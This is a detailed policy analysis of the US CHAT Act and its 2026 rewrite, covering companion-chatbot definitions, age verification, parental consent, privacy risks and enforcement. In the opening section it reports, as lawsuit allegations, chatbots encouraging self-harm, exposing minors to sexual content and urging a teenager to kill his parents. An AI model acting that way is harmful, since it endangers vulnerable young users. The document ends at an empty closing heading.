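# Reactions to Jon Husted's CHAT Act from parents' advocates, industry and civil libertarians

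## What the bill would require, who backed it and who opposed it

The Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act is a US Senate bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots and minors' access to them. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced it as S. 2714 on 4 September 2025. At the end of July 2026, Husted and Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, announced a rewritten version, the CHAT Act 2.0 (S. 5154). Neither version has become law, and Husted lost his seat in the November 2026 election.

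Companion chatbots are programs that converse with a user, by text or voice, as a friend, partner or therapist would. Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters, is a prominent example and the only one Husted named. The Office of Sen. Jon Husted argued for the law in *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content* (2025) by citing chatbots that had prompted users to harm themselves and had exposed minors to adult content. It also said that in Texas a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged a teenager to kill his parents because they restricted his screen time. The Texas example matches an allegation, not a court's finding, in a lawsuit that two families filed against the company in December 2024. Husted's office did not estimate how often any of these harms occur.

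### The duties in the 2025 bill

The full text, the U.S. Congress' *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025), applies to any person who owns, operates or makes available a companion chatbot to people in the United States. It treats everyone under 18 as a minor. A company within its reach would have to:

- make every user, adult or child, open an account before talking to the chatbot;
- verify the age of each new account holder by a commercially available method "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy", and freeze all existing accounts on the day the law takes effect until their holders pass the same kind of check;
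- link each minor's account to a parent's account, which the company must also verify, and obtain verifiable parental consent, meaning permission by a method that is supposed to show that the person consenting really is the parent;
- monitor conversations for suicidal ideation, inform the parent immediately of any such exchange, and give both child and parent the contact details of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline;
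- block minors from any companion chatbot that engages in sexually explicit communication;
- show a pop-up at the start of each conversation, and at least every 60 minutes after that, telling the user that the other party is not human;
- limit the age data it collects and stores to what it strictly needs for verifying age, obtaining consent or keeping compliance records.

Some of these duties differ from how Husted's office described them. The office promised helpline details to "any user" who discusses suicide or self-harm, but the bill defines suicidal ideation as something a minor expresses, so the monitoring duty does not clearly cover adults. The rule on sexual content applies to the whole chatbot, so filtering what minors see would not be enough. A company whose chatbot produces explicit text for adults would have to bar minors from it or build them a separate one.

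The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and state attorneys general would enforce the bill. The FTC could treat a violation as a breach of one of its own rules against unfair or deceptive practices. A state could sue on behalf of its residents for an injunction, damages or restitution, but not while the FTC had a case pending against the same company for the same violation. The bill gives parents no right to sue. The FTC would have 180 days from enactment to issue guidance, and companies' duties would begin after a year. A safe harbor clause would shield companies from liability if they rely in good faith on the age information users give them, follow the FTC's guidance and conform to accepted standards for age verification.

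### The case for the bill

Husted argued that adults, including "corporate creators", have a responsibility to protect children when chatbots show them explicit material or encourage dangerous behaviour. Most of the bill's requirements follow from that view. A parent would decide whether a child may use a companion chatbot at all, and would be told immediately if the child talked to it about suicide. Husted also said that America has to lead the world in developing AI, and that safeguards would let people enjoy its benefits. His office said the bill's limits on data collection would protect users' sensitive information from the platform itself and in any later breach.

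By 2026 Husted was arguing that children need the same protection in the digital world as in the physical one. Kim, whose office mentioned that he is the father of two young boys, said parents want peace of mind while their children grow up among algorithms and AI.

The one outside endorsement in Husted's 2025 announcement came from Count on Mothers, a research group that surveys American mothers and takes the results to legislators. Its founder, Jennifer Bransford, said that mothers of all political views want technology companies to be accountable for how their tools affect children, and that they "overwhelmingly support" age verification and alerts to parents about mental health risks. On the broader question of regulation, she said that 97% of US mothers believe the federal government should require technology companies to prevent and reduce harm to minors, including through suicide prevention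 and protection from exploitation.

Husted's office gave no sample size, question wording or date for the 97% figure, so readers cannot check it. It cannot come from the group's best-documented survey on AI, because Husted published the figure before that survey took place. *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools* (Klein, 2026), published in the trade newspaper Education Week, reports that 2,290 mothers answered the survey between 20 October and 30 November 2025.

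For an earlier study of youth vaping, in April 2024, Count on Mothers gathered answers from 595 mothers in 49 states through Google advertisements, Instagram posts and word of mouth, and encouraged recipients to pass the questionnaire on. The group tried to balance the sample politically, but the sample was not random because the respondents selected themselves. If the 97% figure comes from the same method, it applies only to the mothers who chose to answer and cannot support a precise claim about American mothers in general.

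As Bransford reported it, the survey proposition states a goal but not the bill's methods, so a mother who dislikes the idea of scanning her driving licence could readily agree with it. The figure is evidence that mothers who answer such surveys want federal action. Even with a flawless sample, it would be little evidence of whether they want frozen accounts, identity checks for adults or linked parental accounts.

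Support can drop when pollsters ask about methods rather than goals. *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections* (2026), a survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 95% of adults agreed that children need protection from certain online material and features. Only "more than half" supported the bill's most disputed requirement, age verification for AI, including AI companions.

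Other polls found support for particular safeguards. The National Parents Union's *NPU POLL* (2026) found that 86% of parents favoured legally requiring chatbots to warn minors before showing content on subjects such as violence or self-harm. The union also called for alerts to parents, parental controls and age verification "with real teeth", which overlap heavily with Husted's proposals. However, it was campaigning over the KIDS Act, a separate package in the House of Representatives, so its position is not an endorsement of the CHAT Act. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reported overwhelming agreement that companies should not deploy chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors, which is close to what the bill provides. It also found that 90% of Americans would let families sue an AI company whose products contributed to harms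 such as a child's suicide, a right the 2025 bill does not give them.

Favourable polls are easier to find than named endorsers. Neither *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (Office of Sen. Jon Husted, 2026) nor *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Andy Kim, 2026) quotes any outside group in support of the CHAT Act 2.0. Groups can support a bill without appearing in a press release, but sponsors have good reason to list their supporters. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsors a House version, H.R. 7218, which has the same main duties but defines the chatbots it covers more narrowly. He had no cosponsors as of May 2026, according to PRIA's *CHAT Act*, a page on a website that summarises legislation.

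Two other Senate bills competed for the same supporters. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. The CHATBOT Act, from Republican Ted Cruz, Democrat Brian Schatz and two colleagues, would require AI companies to set up "family accounts" through which parents consent to and manage their children's use of chatbots.

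The CHATBOT Act, whose lead sponsor, Cruz, chairs the committee that handles both bills, has more visible organised support than Husted's CHAT Act. The office of Sen. John Curtis, another of its sponsors, named 18 supporting organisations and said there were many others. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association, the AI-safety groups Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the anti-exploitation groups NCOSE and Street Grace, and conservative organisations such as Concerned Women for America's legislative committee. Several are child-protection groups of the kind one would expect to support Husted's bill, though backing one bill does not imply opposing the other.

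### The opponents

Opposition to the CHAT Act (2025) organised quickly. On 16 September 2025, twelve days after Husted introduced the bill, 13 organisations wrote to Cruz and to Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asking them to think again. The letter, available from the R Street Institute (2025), has these signatories:

| Type of organisation | Signatories |
|---|---|
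| Free-market think tanks and advocacy groups | Taxpayers Protection Alliance, Abundance Institute, American Consumer Institute, Competitive Enterprise Institute, Consumer Choice Center, Libertas Institute, Pelican Institute for Public Policy, R Street Institute |
| Technology-policy think tank | Information Technology and Innovation Foundation |
| Economic consultancy | Ginn Economic Consulting |
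| Technology trade groups | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice |
| Child-safety group | Stop Child Predators |

Eight of the letter's 13 signatories favor lighter regulation on principle, and two are trade groups for technology companies, some of which the bill could bind. These positions are a reason to check the signatories' claims against the bill's text, but not to dismiss them. Stop Child Predators is an unusual signatory. Its signature shows that not all child-safety advocates supported Husted's bill, but the letter does not include a separate explanation of the group's reasons.

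The signatories credited Husted with "noble intentions" but objected mainly that the bill's definition covers far too many products and that checking ages and parenthood would expose families' personal data. The letter contains no First Amendment argument and no objection to the bill's alerts about suicidal talk, its block on sexually explicit chatbots or its hourly notice. It also does not discuss the harms that prompted the bill.

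The signatories also objected on competition grounds, writing that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance while small ones often cannot. They added that small developers are worse at guarding sensitive data. The bill's text gives the competition argument some support, because it applies to "any person" who offers a companion chatbot and has no exemption for small firms. However, the signatories did not estimate what compliance would cost. They recommended applying existing consumer law and educating the public instead of adding new rules. They did not identify a law that already requires a chatbot company to alert a parent or to keep sexual content from a child, which makes their alternative a rather weak answer to Husted.

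Signatories have since made the same case about chatbot legislation in general. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) counted age verification among the ineffective measures that legislators have carried over from social media bills. Ambrose recommended parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

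No civil-liberties organisations appear on the letter. In the week Husted and Kim announced their bill, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, attacked a different federal chatbot bill, Cruz's CHATBOT Act. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objected that Cruz's bill would impose a single approach to parenting on all families. Parts of this criticism may also apply to the CHAT Act where the two bills share a mechanism.

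### From committee to the end of the Congress

The Senate referred the CHAT Act (2025) to the Commerce Committee on the day Husted introduced it, and it appears to have stayed there. The CHAT Act 2.0 was partly a response to critics of the first bill. Husted's office said it would address "several industry concerns" by leaving out customer-service and video-game bots. The new version also replaces the single set of duties with three tiers, for educational, companion and health chatbots, and calls for age assurance, a broader term than age verification that can include estimating a user's age.

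Some tiers are much stricter than others. According to PRIA's *CHAT Act 2.0*, an educational chatbot would have to remind a minor every three hours that it is an AI. A companion chatbot would have to do so every hour, prompt the minor to take a break every 90 minutes, and keep almost no lasting memory of the child. Minors could use a mental-health chatbot only under a licensed professional's supervision.

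A week after the announcement, on 5 August 2026, the Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media platforms (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The wider package also covered chatbots. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, described a requirement for "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's access, the central feature of Cruz's CHATBOT Act. At the end of August, PRIA still listed the CHAT Act 2.0 only as introduced, with Kim as its sole cosponsor, and it does not seem to have advanced since.

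Husted then lost his seat to the former Democratic senator Sherrod Brown in a special election on 3 November 2026. Brown led by 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the estimated vote counted, according to *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026). Ohio's governor had appointed Husted in January 2025 to replace J.D. Vance, the incoming vice president.

Husted's term ends on 15 December 2026 under Ohio law, and state officials told the Marietta Times that he would serve it in full (*Ohio's US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*, 2026). The Senate has to be in session to swear in a successor. If it adjourns before that date, Brown expects to take office on 3 January 2027 (Brown, *Answering your questions*, 2026).

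The current Congress ends that same day, and every bill that has not passed lapses. Supporters of a lapsed bill must reintroduce it under a new number and take it back through committee. This can long delay even a popular bill, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 14 May 2025, as Common Sense Media (2025) announced, and then waited almost 15 months for the committee vote. The CHAT Act has never come near a floor vote, and Kim is the only one of the two senators who introduced the 2026 version who will be in the next Senate to revive it.

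## Which chatbots the bill would cover

The bill's duties apply only to companies that offer a "companion AI chatbot", so the definition of that term determines how many Americans would have to prove their age to use an everyday product. Under the 2025 text from the U.S. Congress, AI software counts if its "primary purpose" is simulating "interpersonal or emotional interaction, friendship, companionship, or therapeutic communication". The text lists no exceptions and defines none of those terms.

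### The objection that all conversation is interpersonal

The R Street Institute's coalition letter, *S. 2714, the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act* (2025), called this definition "hopelessly broad" because of the word "interpersonal". It argued that because generative AI tools imitate the way people talk to one another, the bill would cover "essentially all major chatbots", including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. It said the bill could also reach Apple's Siri, Amazon's Echo speakers, customer-support chats and AI-driven characters in video games.

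David McGarry, research director at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which led the letter, explained the reasoning in the Washington Examiner article *Jon Husted’s AI age verification bill is dangerous for children’s privacy* (2025). He wrote that a Google search takes stilted search terms and returns links, whereas ChatGPT lets people ask in ordinary language and answers much as a person would. In his view, language is inherently interpersonal, and the ability to simulate a conversation is the "primary appeal" of generative AI.

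Another signatory made the same case in the Consumer Choice Center's *The CHAT Act*. It also cited Duolingo, a language-learning app with a chatbot for practicing conversation, and noted that OpenAI had made ChatGPT's personality warmer partly because users found it too formal. Reason's *The CHAT Act Won't Protect Kids, But it Might Break the Internet* predicted that developers would have to either check identity documents across their platforms or censor their products until they became unusable.

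### What "primary purpose" leaves out

These critics mostly pass over a limit in the definition, which covers a chatbot only if simulating such interaction is its "primary purpose". Without that limit, the definition does look almost boundless. The letter quotes the two words without discussing them, the Consumer Choice Center begins its quotation just after them, and Reason shortens the test to anything that "simulates emotional interaction".

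McGarry's remark about "primary appeal" comes closest to an answer, but how a product works is different from its purpose. People converse with a shop's service bot to return a pair of shoes, or with Siri to set a timer. Courts also often interpret a vague term in a list by the terms around it, which helps companies here. Next to "friendship" and "companionship", "interpersonal" probably means something more personal than an exchange of sentences. The customer-service example is therefore weak, and the voice-assistant examples are not much stronger.

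The bill is less clear about video games. A game's purpose is to entertain, but a character in it may be meant to befriend the player, and the bill does not specify whether the "system or program" is the whole game or the single character.

General assistants are the hardest to classify. In *Breaking Down The CHAT Act*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press, Sparzynski and Frei (2025) concluded that the definition appears to include Replika, Character.AI and similar apps, which they thought reasonable given the risks. They warned that it could also extend to ChatGPT and Gemini, because people increasingly use these for companionship. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise says all-purpose services often serve in "companion-like ways".

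Whether such use brings an assistant under the bill depends on whose purpose counts, which the text does not specify. "Exists for" suggests the maker's purpose, and OpenAI or Google could reply that they built a tool for answering questions, writing and coding. A regulator who looked at actual use would still have to show that companionship was the main use, not just a common one. That makes coverage of general assistants less likely than the critics claimed. But even modest doubt could matter a great deal, because a company that wrongly assumed it was exempt would have failed to freeze every existing account on the day the law took effect.

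FTC guidance could reduce, but not end, the doubt about what "primary purpose" means. Under the 2025 bill, a company could cite the guidance as evidence of compliance, but the FTC could not bring a case just because a company departed from it. The FTC would have to allege a breach of the Act itself, and a court would then decide what the phrase means.

Reason also warned that removing interpersonal behaviour from chatbots could mean deleting much of their training data. The 2025 bill contains no rule about training data.

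### The exclusions in the House bill and the CHAT Act 2.0

Mike Lawler's House version answers the objection more directly than Husted's rewrite does. Its draft text from the U.S. Congress carries the date 20 October 2025, about five weeks after the coalition letter, and Lawler introduced the bill as H.R. 7218 on 22 January 2026, as the U.S. Congress records. The draft drops "interpersonal" and keeps only emotional interaction, friendship, companionship and therapeutic communication. It also excludes three kinds of product:

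- bots that businesses or others use only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis, internal research or technical assistance;
- video-game bots that reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other unrelated topics;
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.

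The list closely matches the letter's examples, although Siri, which runs on phones, does not fit neatly under an exclusion for stand-alone speakers. The word "only" limits the first exclusion, for productivity, so ChatGPT's maker could not rely on it, because ChatGPT does many things besides help with office work.

Husted and Kim kept "interpersonal" in the *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* but narrowed the definition in other ways. The simulated relationship must now extend "across multiple interactions". The bill excludes chatbots that have no memory function and cannot build on what a user has told them, such as assistants with pre-programmed responses. It also excludes more capable chatbots if their makers program them for a "highly specialized and narrow task". The examples are chatbots for customer service, business operations, productivity, and research or analysis, along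 with some stand-alone voice assistants and some video-game bots.

Sen. Jon Husted's office says the rewritten bill answers industry concerns, and the customer-service exclusion supports that claim. The claim is overstated for video games, because their exclusion covers only a bot that is limited to the game and cannot discuss anything else, including suicide and sex. A game character that can chat freely could still count as a companion chatbot if its primary purpose is to simulate friendship.

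The productivity exclusion does not resolve the doubt about general assistants either. It is part of the exception for narrow tasks, and a product that writes poems, plans holidays and debugs code is not limited to a narrow task. The company that makes it would still have to argue that companionship is not the product's primary purpose.

### The three tiers

The rewrite also extends the bill to a group of products that the 2025 definition probably did not reach. A chatbot that exists for "primarily educational purposes, including tutoring" now counts as a companion chatbot, even if nobody treats it as a friend. Husted and Kim offset this by varying the duties with the risk:

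- **Tier I, educational chatbots.** These must not be capable of offering companionship or therapeutic communication, or of creating a strong "parasocial" attachment, meaning a one-sided emotional bond. They may not claim to be human or a licensed professional.
- **Tier II, companion chatbots.** Companies market these, or people reasonably use them, mainly for simulated friendship or similar interaction, and not for mental health support. Operators must publish a protocol for detecting suicidal talk and referring minors to a crisis line. The chatbot itself may not counsel a minor in crisis.
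- **Tier III, health chatbots.** Companies market these, or people reasonably use them, for mental health treatment or "quasi-therapeutic support". They may not give a minor a diagnosis or make a treatment decision, and must suggest a break every hour.

In all three tiers, a company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexually explicit communication with minors or simulating a romance with them. These rules target what the chatbot does, so a tutoring company whose product already avoids such behaviour would face a lighter burden than under the 2025 version of the bill.

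Some AI tutors would fit neither tier. Many tutors that run on a general language model can hold a friendly conversation if a pupil starts one, and a tutor capable of companionship does not qualify for tier I. It does not qualify for tier II either, unless people mainly use it for company. A tutor in neither tier would have to follow the basic rules, but not the tier I requirement to remind minors every three hours that it is an AI. A more limited tutor would have to give that reminder, even though a child would be less likely to confide in it.

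Tier II chatbots may keep almost no memory of earlier interactions with a minor, yet the bill's definition covers only companions that simulate a relationship "across multiple interactions". A company that offered a memoryless companion solely to minors could therefore argue that complying with the memory limit put it outside the bill. The argument might fail, since a child can return daily to a chatbot that has no memory.

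Sen. Jon Husted's office also listed "pre-deployment risk assessments" among the safeguards for higher-risk systems. The bill text it released requires a risk management programme for health chatbots, with continual monitoring and record-keeping, but does not require an assessment before launch.

### Four products under the two definitions

The following table applies both Senate definitions to four typical products.

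| Product | CHAT Act (2025) | CHAT Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play companion app | Covered, because simulated relationships are its main purpose | Covered, normally in tier II |
| General assistant | Doubtful, though its maker can point to other main purposes | Still doubtful, and too general for the narrow-task exclusion |
| Language tutor | Probably not covered, because conversation is a way of teaching | Probably covered as an educational chatbot |
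| Shop's service bot | Probably not covered, but the text does not exclude it | Excluded by name |

The main uncertainty about the role-play app under the rewritten bill is which tier it would fall into. If teenagers reasonably use it for therapy-like support, it could move into tier III, and minors could then use it only under a licensed professional's supervision. The company's marketing alone would not determine the tier, because the tiers also depend on how an app is used.

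The language tutor's position changes most. Its maker might argue that the bill excludes it because teaching Spanish is a "highly specialized and narrow task". But Husted and Kim expressly named tutoring as something the bill covers, and that provision would have little effect if every single-subject tutor were excluded. A court would probably prefer a reading that gives the provision some effect.

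### Industry's silence on the rewrite

No technology company or trade association appears to have commented publicly on the CHAT Act 2.0. The nearest statement is a letter about other bills, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, sent to the Senate Commerce Committee six days after Husted and Kim introduced their rewrite. CCIA (2026) complained that recent revisions to another chatbot bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, had removed the bill's "primary function" limit, and argued that it might now apply to assistants that are one feature among many on a larger platform. This complaint makes sense only if such a limit excludes many products, a point that critics of the 2025 CHAT Act did not address.

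CCIA wanted that bill to cover only systems "designed and marketed" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The companion part of the CHAT Act 2.0 definition comes fairly close to this, but the educational part does not. CCIA would probably object to that part, because it counted educational services among the low-risk products that the other bills could end up covering.

In August 2026, Ambrose, whose think tank signed the 2025 coalition letter, also recommended clear definitions with "carveouts". The rewritten bill came closer to its critics' position on that general point.

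### Exemptions as loopholes

Some child-safety advocates have the opposite worry, that exemptions let the largest companies escape regulation. Their evidence comes mainly from state bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in March 2026 that closely resembled an Oregon law but added protections for companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have spared companies such as Meta and Google. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, said that such laws would let legislators feel they had fixed the problem while minors remained unprotected.

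Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, accused lobbyists of supplying whole bills and working through proxy groups. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, had seen no model bill and said only that Google's requests were consistent. As Transformer argued, the similar wording suggests coordination, but it does not prove that Google wrote the exemptions.

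The year before, two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in six months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Those sums covered many technology bills, so they do not show how much the groups spent on chatbot definitions.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that every such law except Hawaii's exempts business chatbots or those with other narrow functions. Exempting a shop's customer service bot poses little risk to children. Exempting a chatbot because of the platform it appears on is riskier, because a child can grow as attached to a character inside a social media app as to one in its own app.

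The U.S. Congress' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a House bill from Iowa Republican Mariannette Miller-Meeks, has an exemption of this riskier kind. It would exclude a chatbot that is a feature of other software, if the primary purpose is something other than simulating human conversation. The wording leaves unclear whether this means the purpose of the software or of the feature. If it means the software, a simulated friend inside a photo-sharing app could be exempt.

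The CHAT Act 2.0 has no such exemption. A simulated friend would count as a companion chatbot wherever a company put it, unless another exclusion applied. The bill is more lenient than Lawler's draft on voice assistants. Lawler's draft denies the exclusion to a speaker whose outputs are "likely to elicit emotional responses", whereas Husted and Kim's bill denies it to one "designed to" elicit them. A company whose voice assistant unintentionally won children's affection could therefore still claim the Senate exclusion, as long as the assistant did not sustain relationships across interactions.

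## Age checks and parental consent: privacy and enforcement

The maker of any chatbot that meets the definition must find out which users are children and involve their parents. The two versions of the bill do this very differently. The difference can be illustrated with a 40-year-old and a 15-year-old who already have accounts with the same role-play companion app.

### Two users under the 2025 bill

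The 2025 text of the CHAT Act would require companies to freeze existing accounts on the day the law took effect. To regain access, each user would have to provide age information that the company could verify by a "commercially available method or process". The company would then classify the user as an adult or a minor.

The adult's account would start working again. The 15-year-old's would stay closed until the company had linked it to a parent's account, verified that account and obtained the parent's consent. Even with consent, the company would have to block the teenager from sexually explicit chatbots. It would also have to tell the parent immediately about any expression of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the parent would have no right to read the conversations.

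The bill does not make clear whether "verifying" a parental account means confirming that its holder is an adult or that the adult is this child's parent. It also does not define verifiable parental consent, mention legal guardians or specify what happens when the teenager turns 18. The consent rule and the block on explicit chatbots apply only if the age check identifies the user as a minor, so a 15-year-old who passed as an adult would get neither protection, and the company would have no parent to alert.

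### The same users under the CHAT Act 2.0

The rewritten bill would take effect sooner, 180 days after enactment, but it drops the freeze. Its age requirement applies to a person "seeking to establish an account", so it is unclear whether either existing user would have to do anything. The company would still owe duties to the 15-year-old, because the bill defines a minor by actual age, not by what the company knows. The company could not notify a parent about suicidal talk without knowing that the user was a minor and how to reach the parent, so a cautious company would probably ask existing users for their ages anyway.

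If the two opened new accounts, each would provide "an age assurance that includes the age and date of birth". The adult could then start chatting, but the 15-year-old or a parent would also have to supply contact details for a parent or guardian. The company would turn on alerts about suicidal talk and controls that let the parent monitor and limit use. Nobody would have to consent, and the bill does not require the company to check whose contact details it has received, so a 15-year-old with a second email address could pose as the parent.

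The text does not define "age assurance" or settle whether a self-declared birth date is enough. Ambrose read the provision as "self-reporting of age" and welcomed the change. The wording mostly supports that reading, since the user provides the information and the 2025 requirement to use a method designed for accuracy is gone. Legislators can expressly rule out self-declaration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that under the SCREEN Act, a Senate bill on sexually explicit websites, asking users to confirm they are not minors is not enough.

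The word "includes", however, suggests that a birth date is only part of an age assurance. The FTC could settle the question, since the CHAT Act 2.0 expressly lets it make binding rules, whereas the 2025 bill only required it to issue guidance. Without such a rule, a 15-year-old could probably get an adult account by typing a false birth year.

### The privacy objection and the bill's limits on data

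The R Street Institute's coalition letter called age verification the 2025 bill's "fundamental fault". It argued that companies usually verify age by scanning identity documents or faces, and that the scans end up in large databases that hackers can breach. Parents would have to hand over even more information to prove who they are and that they are the child's legal guardian. The Consumer Choice Center warned of a "privacy and compliance nightmare".

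EFF raised the same concern about four other bills in its letter of 5 August 2026, which does not mention the CHAT Act. EFF argued that a service cannot reliably identify teenagers without asking adults to prove they are adults. It also rejected the comparison with showing identification at a bar, because a bouncer looks at the card and gives it back, while an online age checker may save the information to a database.

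The 2025 bill does not name government identification, face scans or any other method of checking age. The coalition letter omits the bill's "strictly necessary" limit on age data, which weakens its account of the bill.

The limit has gaps. A company could keep evidence of each check as a compliance record, and the bill sets no deadline for deleting it. The limit covers "age information provided by a user for age verification", which may not include a birth certificate or custody order that a parent sends to prove their relationship to the child. It binds the chatbot's provider but does not mention the outside firms that often carry out age checks.

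The CHAT Act 2.0 would probably lead companies to collect less data, but it omits the limit on age data and would not protect an adult's birth date. It would instead bar companies from selling or sharing a minor's data without verifiable parental consent, restrict targeted advertising and let minors delete their chat history.

Sen. Jon Husted's office said these provisions were in line with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 law that requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The comparison is only partly right, because Husted and Kim's bill covers everyone under 18 but requires consent before a company passes the data on, not before it collects it.

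### Where the letter's figures come from

The signatories supported their warning by saying that 25% of children will be victims of identity fraud or theft by age 18. They took the figure from R Street Institute's *Child Identity Theft Is a Huge Problem. The Solutions Are Simple*, which attributes it to research by Experian, a credit-reporting company. An earlier account on the legal news site JD Supra gives the estimate as "up to 25 percent", so the words "up to" seem to have been dropped later. According to the same account, Experian handled 25,000 to 30,000 cases of identity theft and fraud a year, of which 17% affected children. That is about 4,000 to 5,000 children, though many victims never contact Experian.

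The commentary that the signatories quoted blames the Social Security Administration for issuing numbers that fraudsters have already used, and the tax authorities for failing to warn parents. It is not about age checks. Deseret News reported that 86% of cases in Experian's 2018 survey of child victims and victims' parents centred on a stolen Social Security number, but the CHAT Act does not require anyone to provide such a number.

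R Street Institute's *25 percent of kids will face identity theft before turning 18* links age checks on social media to identity theft, arguing that they would give more parties access to Social Security numbers and other sensitive records. It also acknowledges that about a third of child victims knew the thief, a kind of theft that age-check laws would not affect. The 25% figure is a reason to be careful with children's data, but it does not show how much risk the CHAT Act would add.

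The letter's examples of data exposures are more relevant. AU10TIX, which checks identities for companies such as TikTok and Uber, left administrative credentials exposed online for more than a year, according to 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses*. Hackers could have used them to reach photographs of faces and driving licences. A security researcher obtained some data and showed it to the reporters. The case shows that a specialist can fail at basic security, but no mass theft of documents is known to have resulted.

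The signatories cited TeaOnHer, an app on which men shared dating stories, as an example of a careless small developer. It required government identification from every user, and journalists reached driving licences without a password in less than ten minutes, The Independent reported. SC Media's *Men-focused Tea app alternative exposes user data* reported that nearly 53,000 people were affected. This supports the claim that age checks are riskier when small firms run them. A small chatbot company could hire a specialist instead, but it would have to pay for the service and depend on the specialist's security.

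### The Discord breach

Nine days after the coalition letter, the chat platform Discord discovered a breach that fits the signatories' argument better than any of their own examples. An intruder entered its customer-service system through a vendor's compromised device, according to Discord's *Notice of Data Incident*. The company identified about 70,000 users whose ID photos the intruder may have seen, while the hackers claimed to have more than two million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord blamed the vendor, 5CA, according to Fortune (2026), and told affected users that it had found no evidence of harmful misuse.

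The vendor had been using the photographs to review appeals about age. A company can avoid asking most people for documents by estimating their ages from their faces or behaviour, but it still needs a way to correct mistakes. Under the 2025 bill, an adult whose age the software estimated as 17 would have their account frozen, which would give them a strong reason to upload a driving licence. The bill's data limit would arguably require the company to delete the image after deciding the appeal, unless the company could justify keeping it as a compliance record.

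Companion apps also hold unusually intimate material. Sparzynski and Frei described a leak from two such apps that exposed conversations and other content from 400,000 users, but no identity documents. A similar leak from a company that also stored proof of age could link users' legal names to their sexual or suicidal conversations.

### How accurate a check would have to be

The 2025 bill requires a method "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy" but sets no acceptable error rate. Sparzynski and Frei criticised the phrase as vague about which technologies qualify and how intrusive they may be.

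Face-based age estimation shows why a numerical standard would matter. Ambrose cited a 99.3% success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds for Yoti, a large provider. That is Yoti's published rate for recognising these teenagers as under 21, not under 18, and it means the software misses about seven in every 1,000. A company that used 21 as its cutoff would catch nearly all minors but would also ask many adults aged 18 to 20 for further proof. A cutoff of 18 would affect fewer adults but let more 16- and 17-year-olds through. The overall rate also includes 13-year-olds, who are easier to tell from adults than 17-year-olds are. Ambrose noted that accuracy also varies with image quality, gender and region of birth.

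OpenAI predicts age from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. ChatGPT users wrongly classified as minors can correct the error with a selfie. The bill's 2025 text does not settle whether such a prediction would count as verification. It requires the user to provide age information, and a record of login times is not age information.

### The safe harbor and the enforcers

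The 2025 bill's safe harbor would give companies some protection against this uncertainty, but only if they relied in good faith on users' age information, complied with the FTC's guidance and conformed to accepted standards. A typed birth date would not be enough on its own. The FTC could not otherwise enforce its guidance, but companies would have to follow it to get the protection.

The protection applies to "a violation of this Act", not only to mistakes about age, so a company that qualified might invoke it after failing to alert a parent about suicidal talk. The FTC could make this less likely by covering alerts in its guidance.

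The CHAT Act 2.0 makes the age check easier for companies than the original bill did, but it has no safe harbor and leaves them more exposed when the check fails. Its general conduct rules require only "reasonable measures", so a company that believed a 15-year-old's false birth date could still argue that it had taken such measures to prevent a simulated romance. The duty to notify parents about suicidal talk is not limited to reasonable measures. Under a literal reading, a company could break the law by not contacting the parent of a child it believed to be 30.

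State attorneys general could sue under either version, after notifying the FTC where feasible, and the FTC could then intervene. The rewrite would require the FTC to report every year on whether companies obey the special rules for companion and health chatbots. The reports would not have to cover the age-assurance requirement, so the public might not learn how often children get past it.

### VPNs, offshore services and models run at home

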